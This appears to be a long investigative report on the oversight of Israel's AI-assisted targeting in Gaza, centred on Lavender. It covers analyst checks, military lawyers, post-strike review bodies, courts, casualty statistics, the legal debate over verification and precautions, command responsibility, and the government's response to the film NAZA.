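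Separating analysts from commanders is another safeguard, because an analyst who wants to impress his superiors with a long list of targets cannot order a strike on any of them. Ynet's *'The hardest moments were when hostages were killed by our strikes'* describes the operational side through an Air Force colonel, S., who went to an underground command bunker on the morning of 7 October. The system there plans attacks on high-value targets on several fronts and matches them with bombs. The source in the JNS briefing said that commanders also receive real-time information that people at the start of the process never see. An analyst may therefore honestly remember passing on a name but never have learned that a commander refused the strike.

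Commanders and aircrews called off attacks, according to several official accounts. The JNS source said that the military had cancelled or refused many proposed strikes because of the risk to civilians, and described a dedicated cell that issued warnings and monitored where civilians were. The Jerusalem Post reported that the Air Force had sometimes diverted missiles already in flight when civilians appeared unexpectedly. It added that even during the chaotic rescue of the hostage Noa Argamani in June 2024, officers had enough control to limit the harm to civilians.

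Defence sources said in Ynetnews' *IDF: Hundreds of Gaza targets rejected to protect civilians and hostages* that officers had disqualified hundreds of potential targets because the expected harm might be disproportionate or hostages might be present. They also said that every officer in the process could halt or object to a strike. The article mentions criticism from Yair Golan as leader of the Democrats, a party founded in 2024, so the sources were defending a later campaign than that of October 2023.

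The sources did not say how many targets officers considered, so it is unclear how much scrutiny "hundreds" of disqualifications represents. Disqualifying 500 out of 1,000 would mean the review was very demanding, while disqualifying 500 out of 25,000 would mean officers let 98 per cent through. In its January 2025 statement, the IDF referred to "tens of thousands of targeting missions" in the war, but that figure covers a different period and may not include targets that officers rejected.

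The reasons for these cancellations all concern people near the target, such as civilians who walked into the area or hostages who might be inside. Diverting a missile because a family has come out into the street protects that family, but it does not help a civil defence worker whose file wrongly describes him as a Hamas operative. A legal adviser or commander could also reject a file because the identification is weak, but the IDF has given no figure for how often this happened.

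Israeli military officials told The Jerusalem Post that more errors can happen in an operation like the Argamani rescue because the people involved have less time to understand what is going on. The same is presumably true of an analyst who spends 20 seconds on a name, although he is not rescuing hostages under fire.

In January 2025 the IDF suggested that later checks by commanders might have stopped any strike based on Lavender alone. To do that, a commander would have to know that Lavender was the only basis for the identification. Routine intelligence reports to senior leaders did not include this kind of detail, according to the Washington Post's sources. Strike files may have included it, but if they also left it out, even a careful commander would have seen only that intelligence had identified the man as a militant, and would have had no particular reason to send the file back.

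## Who could check or reverse these decisions, and did they?

An Israeli military lawyer can stop a strike because the lawyer's legal opinion binds the commander, whereas in the United States it is only advice, as Michael Schmitt explains in Just Security's *Expert Backgrounder*, an August 2026 account of Israeli military justice. A commander who disagrees can take the question to more senior lawyers. The Military Advocate General, who heads the legal corps, has the final say, subject to the Attorney General's oversight. Lawyers serving with a unit answer to other lawyers, not its commander, so they have less reason to tell him what he wants to hear. Schmitt, who was a consultant to an Israeli commission that reviewed this system, considers its design sound but takes no position on how it has performed in this war.

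The Military Advocate General could therefore have ruled against the order that let mid-ranking officers risk killing 20 civilians, or against adopting Lavender's lists based on one sample. Yifat Tomer-Yerushalmi held the post in October 2023. The order took effect, so she either accepted it or did not rule on it in time, but neither the military nor the journalists have said which. Perhaps nobody asked her about the lists, since a change in how analysts check names can look like an internal intelligence matter.

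A lawyer who can veto a single strike and a commander who later checks it both rely on the information in the target's file. If the file records only that the man belongs to Hamas's military wing, the lawyer will correctly advise that he is a lawful target. The military has not said how many strikes its lawyers vetoed, or why.

Critics think the legal review did more to justify strikes than to prevent them, a view that TRT Haber, the news channel of Turkey's state broadcaster, attributed to a later +972 investigation. Ben Saul, the UN Special Rapporteur on human rights and counterterrorism, told +972 Magazine that Israel has lawyers, procedures and rules of engagement to help it follow the law, but that overreliance on the software gave the devastation a veneer of rationality. Neither account describes a lawyer who approved a strike he believed was unlawful. Only the files or testimony from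 the lawyers would show how often they refused.

### About 150 incidents

Checks after a strike usually begin with a complaint, which can come from a soldier, a victim's family, a human rights group or a newspaper. Military prosecutors send apparent crimes such as looting straight to the military police. Airstrikes are harder to classify, because civilian deaths can be lawful or result from a reasonable mistake. Prosecutors can refer unclear cases to the General Staff's Fact-Finding and Assessment Mechanism, a body led by a major general that employs specialists in intelligence, targeting and weapons. It establishes what happened, and the prosecutors then decide whether to open a criminal investigation. Israeli law makes the mechanism's findings privileged to encourage soldiers to speak freely, so outsiders see only what the military chooses to publish.

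The most recent official count, in the IDF's *Criminal Investigation Decisions Regarding 5 Incidents* (19 August 2026), is that the mechanism has reviewed about 150 incidents since the war began and passed them to prosecutors. The Jerusalem Post wrongly described all 150 as criminal investigations. The IDF announced decisions on five of them, and only two led to criminal investigations.

The published figures count different stages of the process and cannot simply be added together.

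| Date | What the figure counts | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Criminal investigations ordered, including for abuse of detainees and destruction of property | 74 | Just Security, citing the IDF |
| April 2025 | Preliminary reviews | Over 1,000 | The Jerusalem Post |
| April 2025 | In-depth examinations | About 350 | The Jerusalem Post |
| April 2025 | Incidents sent to military lawyers | About 51 | The Jerusalem Post |
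| August 2026 | Completed reviews passed to prosecutors | About 150 | IDF |
| August 2026 | Soldiers indicted | 10 | Just Security |
| August 2026 | Soldiers convicted at trial | 2 | Just Security |

The military struck 15,000 targets in the first 35 days. The 150 reviews would have covered 1 per cent of those strikes if all of them had concerned that period, but at least four of the five published cases happened later.

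Of the five cases, the killing of seven World Central Kitchen aid workers on 1 April 2024 most resembles Lavender wrongly marking someone as a militant. Troops saw a gunman on an aid truck and concluded that Hamas had taken over the convoy. They later mistook other people for armed men, tracked their vehicles for about half an hour without managing to reach the charity, and then struck. Herzi Halevi, then Chief of Staff, removed a major and a reserve colonel from their posts and formally reprimanded three senior officers, including the head of Southern Command. The prosecutors found serious failures in the identification but no reasonable suspicion of a crime.

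By the same reasoning, an officer who approved a strike on a civilian because intelligence had wrongly listed the civilian as a militant would probably not face charges either. The two incidents that led to criminal investigations were the deaths of five-year-old Hind Rajab, members of her family and the ambulance crew sent to save her, and the shooting of 15 people, including medics, in Tel al-Sultan. None of the five decisions concerns a planned strike on a suspected militant in his home.

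The indictments that Schmitt describes are for beating a detainee, mistreating detainees and theft. Even detention cases seldom end in conviction. *End of the Sde Teiman Abuse Case* (Shany and Cohen, 2026) reports that the new Military Advocate General, Itay Ofir, withdrew charges of serious abuse that his predecessor had brought against soldiers. According to Haaretz figures reported by TRT Haber, none of the military's 57 criminal investigations into deaths in custody led to an indictment, although the deaths occurred where there were cameras and potential witnesses. An unlawful airstrike would be harder to prove, because much of the evidence is under rubble or in classified files.

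The military says the mechanism examines "exceptional" incidents. Suppose planners expect a strike on a junior militant's home to kill 18 civilians, the limit is 20, and 18 die. The strike is not exceptional by the military's own standards, so it may not be reviewed, even if the limit itself is the problem. TRT World's *Cycle of impunity* reports a similar criticism from the Israeli human rights group Yesh Din, which says the mechanism never reviews broader policy, including the rules of engagement.

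Someone could still ask for such a review. A letter to Ofir dated 1 December 2025, published by Verfassungsblog (2026), said he still had a duty to investigate a suspected war crime that his predecessors had failed to investigate. Legal sources in the IDF admitted to The Jerusalem Post that the August decisions had taken too long.

### The Chief of Staff and Nasser Hospital

The Chief of Staff can change a practice without a criminal case. He can tighten the civilian-harm threshold, as the military did from November 2023, or dismiss an officer within days.

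On 25 August 2025, soldiers of the Golani Brigade fired at Nasser Hospital in Khan Younis and killed at least 20 people, five of them journalists. The military's initial inquiry, which Ynet reported the next day, found that the soldiers had seen a camera on the hospital grounds and believed Hamas was using it to direct attacks on them. They fired without the required authorisation, and used shells instead of precision-guided munitions. Eyal Zamir, by then Chief of Staff, ordered a deeper investigation into the authorisation process and the decisions in the field. The military said six of the dead were Hamas fighters.

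No account of the attack suggests that software played any part in it. The inquiry could identify the breach quickly because a clear rule required the high command to approve an attack on a hospital, and it had not approved this one. A strike on a man whom Lavender had marked would be harder to investigate. If superiors had told analysts to check only whether a target was male, an analyst who did so would have followed his instructions, and the investigator would have to decide whether those instructions were lawful.

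Finding a breach did not guarantee visible consequences. The military did not mention Nasser Hospital when it announced its five decisions almost a year later, according to *Israeli military launches criminal probes into killings of Hind Rajab*, an Associated Press report published by PBS.

### Israeli and international courts

Israel's Supreme Court has unusually wide powers over the military. Human rights groups can petition it directly, and it can rule on whether a tactic is lawful during a war. In a 2006 case on targeted killings, it set conditions for attacking civilians who take part in hostilities, and it counted members of armed groups as such civilians. Before an attack, the army must have well-verified information about the person's identity and activities. Afterward, there must be an independent investigation into whether the army identified the person correctly.

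A 20-second check would be very hard to reconcile with the first condition, and meeting the second in October 2023 would have required investigations on an enormous scale. The military might answer that the judges had occasional killings in mind, and that in a full-scale war it is allowed to attack members of Hamas's armed wing as fighters. Nobody appears to have asked the court to decide this. The wartime petitions Schmitt lists concern food, water, electricity, detention conditions, journalists' access and a suspected operation against a hospital, but not Lavender or the civilian-harm threshold. The court did direct a change of policy on Red Cross visits to detainees, so it was willing to rule against the government during the war.

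The Knesset, Israel's parliament, also oversees the military, partly through committee sessions closed to the public. None of the main investigations or official replies mentions the Knesset examining any of the settings. The government can appoint an independent commission, as it did after Israeli forces killed nine people aboard a ship in an aid flotilla to Gaza in 2010. That commission also examined how Israel investigates alleged violations of the laws of war, and its recommendations led to the fact-finding mechanism.

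International bodies have had more influence on what the military investigates than on how it chose targets. UN experts condemned the use of the Gospel and Lavender in April 2024, according to the OECD's *UN Experts Condemn Israel's Use of AI in Gaza Attacks* (2024), but they have no authority over an army. South Africa has brought a genocide case against Israel at the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states. The International Criminal Court, which tries individuals, has issued a warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu. Neither court has ruled on Lavender's cut-off score or on the limit of 20.

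IDF legal sources told The Jerusalem Post that decisions against soldiers were critical to defending Israel before the International Criminal Court (ICC) and the International Court of Justice (ICJ), and to keeping its supply of foreign weapons. The ICC is meant to step in only when a country does not genuinely investigate, so the military has a practical reason to open cases. But the court proceedings have not led the military to publish its explanations. In a report on wartime strikes that hit Gaza's bakeries, The Jerusalem Post wrote that the IDF cited the ICJ's secrecy rules as its reason for not publishing its answers. The newspaper thought the IDF could have given a summary.

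### Did anyone count the mistakes afterwards?

The military could have estimated how often it attacked the wrong person by investigating a random sample of the people it killed, using evidence it had not used to select them, such as captured membership records. Nobody has reported such a study. The post-strike review that the military described to i24NEWS could show whether a target had died, but confirming his death would not establish that he had been a militant.

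Some officers learned that an estimate of civilian deaths had been too low. Before the Jabalia strike on Ibrahim Biari, the IDF calculated that roughly 100 people would be killed or wounded. A veteran told Haaretz, in testimony relayed by Common Dreams, that he and his colleagues later realised that around 250 had died, partly from Hamas figures they considered plausible. He did not say whether this changed how planners made the next estimate.

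The best-known official record of the dead is a classified database kept by the Military Intelligence Directorate. Common Dreams' *Classified IDF Intel Reveals 83% of Palestinians Killed in Gaza Are Civilians* (2025) summarised a joint investigation by Yuval Abraham and the Guardian's Emma Graham-Harrison. They found that by May 2025 the database listed 8,900 named fighters from Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad as dead or probably dead. These fighters made up 16.8 per cent of the 52,928 deaths Gaza's health ministry had counted by then, and the journalists treated the remaining 83 per cent as civilians.

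Both numbers in the calculation are uncertain. Fighters whom Israel killed but did not identify by name would count as civilians, as would members of smaller armed groups, making the percentage too high. It would be too low if some people listed as probably dead were alive, or if the ministry missed some deaths. The military confirmed that the database existed but said the article's figures were incorrect, without explaining how.

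In September 2026 a military source told JNS that Israel had officially identified 15,000 dead Hamas operatives and that the real number would be "much larger". He said they were harder to count because Hamas had stopped publishing obituaries for its fighters. By then the total death toll was over 73,000, according to *Israel opens criminal probes over killings of Hind Rajab*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. By the same calculation, about 79 per cent of the dead were civilians. If 25,000 fighters had died, the civilian share would be about 66 per cent. The military's objection could lower the civilian share considerably, but about 36,500 fighters would have to have died to make up half of the dead.

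Neither percentage is an error rate for Lavender. If every strike killed one correctly identified militant and five members of his family, 83 per cent of the dead would be civilians even though the software had made no mistakes, and the main problem would be the civilian-harm threshold. If every strike killed only the person it was aimed at, the same figure would mean that five out of six targets had been misidentified, and the main problem would be the cut-off score and the review standard. The database total cannot be used to distinguish between the two cases.

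Reports from combat units were even less reliable. An intelligence source who had served in Gaza told the journalists that "people are promoted to the rank of terrorist after their death". He said that if he had believed the brigade, he would have concluded that it had killed 200 per cent of the Hamas operatives in the area. A battalion in Rafah classed around 100 people it had killed as terrorists, but an officer from the unit said that all but two had been unarmed. The officer's account casts doubt on the battalion's record, although an unarmed person was not necessarily a civilian.

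The named database was a useful check on such reports, because a brigade could not raise its total by calling a stranger a terrorist. But it would not necessarily reveal a mistake by Lavender. If the military recorded a baker as a Hamas operative because Lavender had marked him, and then killed him, his death could be listed in the database as an operative's. TRT Haber reported the +972 investigation's claim that the military recorded as a terrorist everyone it killed after an algorithm had marked them. If that is right, the records could not show how often the software had been wrong. Any civilians wrongly listed among the 8,900 would also tend to make the 83 per cent figure too low, while any fighters missing from the list would tend to make it too high.

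### Was this use of Lavender lawful?

The law requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and to take feasible precautions to spare civilians. In *Automating civilian harm*, a paper from June 2026, the international lawyer Taylor Kate Woodcock and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak argue that the Israeli military did neither.

They argue that a high score shows only that a person resembles known militants, so somebody still has to establish whether the person is one. An officer who listens for a male voice has not done this, and automation bias makes him less likely to look further. They also argue that the military lowered the cut-off when it had aircraft and bombs but no targets left, so the number of people it marked depended on how much it could bomb rather than on the evidence against them.

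On precautions, they object that the military decided in advance how many civilian deaths to accept and often struck suspected militants at home at night, when their families were there. They conclude that the resulting violations were systematic and grave. The Lieber Institute's *Israel's Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology* suggests more cautiously that setting up a system in a way that makes it easier to bomb family homes may itself breach the rules.

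Rehak (2026) went further in a conference talk, *AI as moral red herring in warfare*, and described the actual goal of such systems as producing civilian harm. The evidence for that is weaker than the evidence for careless checking. Rehak calculates that a limit of 15 to 20 deaths for each junior militant means at least 1,500 civilian deaths for every 100 targets, but this treats the maximum an officer could accept as the minimum that would occur. Rehak also relies on existing journalism for the facts, and the claim that the cut-off fell on days without targets comes from one officer.

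Defenders of the military can reasonably reply that the law requires only feasible precautions, meaning those that are practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. It sets no minimum review time or maximum error rate. A commander who reasonably believes that a man is a fighter does not break the law merely by being wrong. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), an article on autonomous weapons, argues that critics of these weapons misread the rule on distinguishing fighters from civilians, which forbids directing attacks at civilians and attacking indiscriminately. Decision-support systems leave more to people than autonomous weapons do, so the argument should apply to them at least as well. If Lavender brings together records that an analyst would otherwise have missed, using it could even be one of the precautions the law requires.

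This reply rebuts the claim that nobody may lawfully use a system like Lavender, but it is a much weaker defence of the 20-second check. The target factory had enough staff for longer reviews, and a man asleep at home was seldom an urgent target. The military also had other ways to learn who was inside a house. Abraham told The Irish Times that operators often, though not always, used spyware to turn on the microphones of phones there before a bombing. Human Rights Watch concluded in *Gaza*, its 2024 summary of the issue, that acting on the tools' recommendations without sufficient scrutiny violates the laws of war if civilians are harmed.

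The legal dispute therefore depends largely on whether analysts opened each file and looked for independent evidence, as the written procedure requires. If they did, most of Woodcock and Rehak's case on verification fails. But if officers adopted the lists as +972's sources described, the appeal to feasibility does not justify what they did.

### When one officer sets a number and another applies it

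Abraham gave The Irish Times the example of a baker whose shop is near a Hamas training compound and who might have operatives' numbers in his phone. Suppose a colonel lowers Lavender's cut-off from 80 to 70, knowing that four in ten of the people added are not militants. The baker scores 74. An analyst, following instructions, confirms only that he is male, and a major approves a strike based on a file that lists him as a Hamas operative.

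Israel is responsible for the conduct of all three men because each acted as a member of its armed forces. A court could decide whether the state broke the law without establishing which of them made the crucial mistake. Schmitt points out that individual guilt for a war crime is a separate question, although the same act can lead to both kinds of responsibility.

To convict someone, a court must consider what he did and knew. The major may have reasonably relied on the intelligence, unless he knew that the unit no longer checked its names. The analyst knew he had not verified the baker's role, but he might have believed that somebody else had. Following orders does not excuse him if the order was manifestly unlawful. The colonel knew more than the others about the errors, but he knew the least about the baker and can say he expected the analyst to catch the mistake. The analyst can say that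 the colonel told him not to look for it.

A commander can also be guilty of his subordinates' crimes if he knew or should have known about them and did not take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. This rule covers commanders who never approved the particular strike. But it requires an underlying crime, which may be hard to show if the major honestly believed the file. *Gaza, Artificial Intelligence, and Kill Lists* (2024), an essay on the legal blog Verfassungsblog, describes a similar concern among human rights organisations, which have warned that no officer may be properly responsible for a violation when targeting becomes routine.

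Genocide is even harder to prove, because a court must find intent to destroy a group. Opinio Juris' *Human in the Loop or Human in the Dark* (2025) argues that AI systems obscure intent and break the chain of evidence linking it to an outcome, so even mass atrocities may go unpunished if no individual's genocidal intent can be proved. The law still treats the software as a tool under human command, so nobody can transfer their guilt to it.

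Written thresholds could make some of these cases easier to prove. A report that showed a 10 per cent error rate and named the officer who read it and approved the lists would be evidence of what he knew. A prosecutor would most want a signed record of the choice of threshold, which RUSI's Noah Sylvia called arguably the point where human involvement matters most.

### The search for the witnesses

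In September 2026, Zamir responded to *NAZA* by instructing the Military Advocate General to examine possible legal measures against the filmmakers, JNS reported. He had first consulted the Military Advocate General, the head of the Air Force, the commander of Unit 8200 and other senior officers. Zamir called the film a deliberate distortion based on "blood libels" and said the military would not allow it to make targets of Israeli soldiers.

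Miki Zohar, the culture minister, accused the directors of treason and called for the state to revoke their citizenship. In October, The Irish Times reported that Netanyahu had told the Attorney General and the Shin Bet to identify the interviewees and put them on trial for damaging Israel's security and diplomatic interests. Protesters surrounded the home of Rachel Szor's parents with banners calling them traitors. Abraham said he and Szor feared for their families and their ability to return home.

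A state has a legitimate interest in protecting secrets, and the interviewees described surveillance methods that Israel may still be using. Harm to its diplomatic interests is a much broader complaint, since any credible evidence of a war crime would cause such harm. The order also gives the Attorney General two conflicting jobs, because she can review the Military Advocate General's decisions not to investigate. Ofir has the same conflict, because he must decide whether the conduct the soldiers described deserves a criminal investigation, and the Chief of Staff has asked him to look for a case against the people who published their accounts.

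The IDF says it cannot assess the credibility of witnesses it cannot identify. An officer who knows who lowered Lavender's cut-off could answer that objection by identifying himself, but this would also reveal his identity to the Shin Bet.
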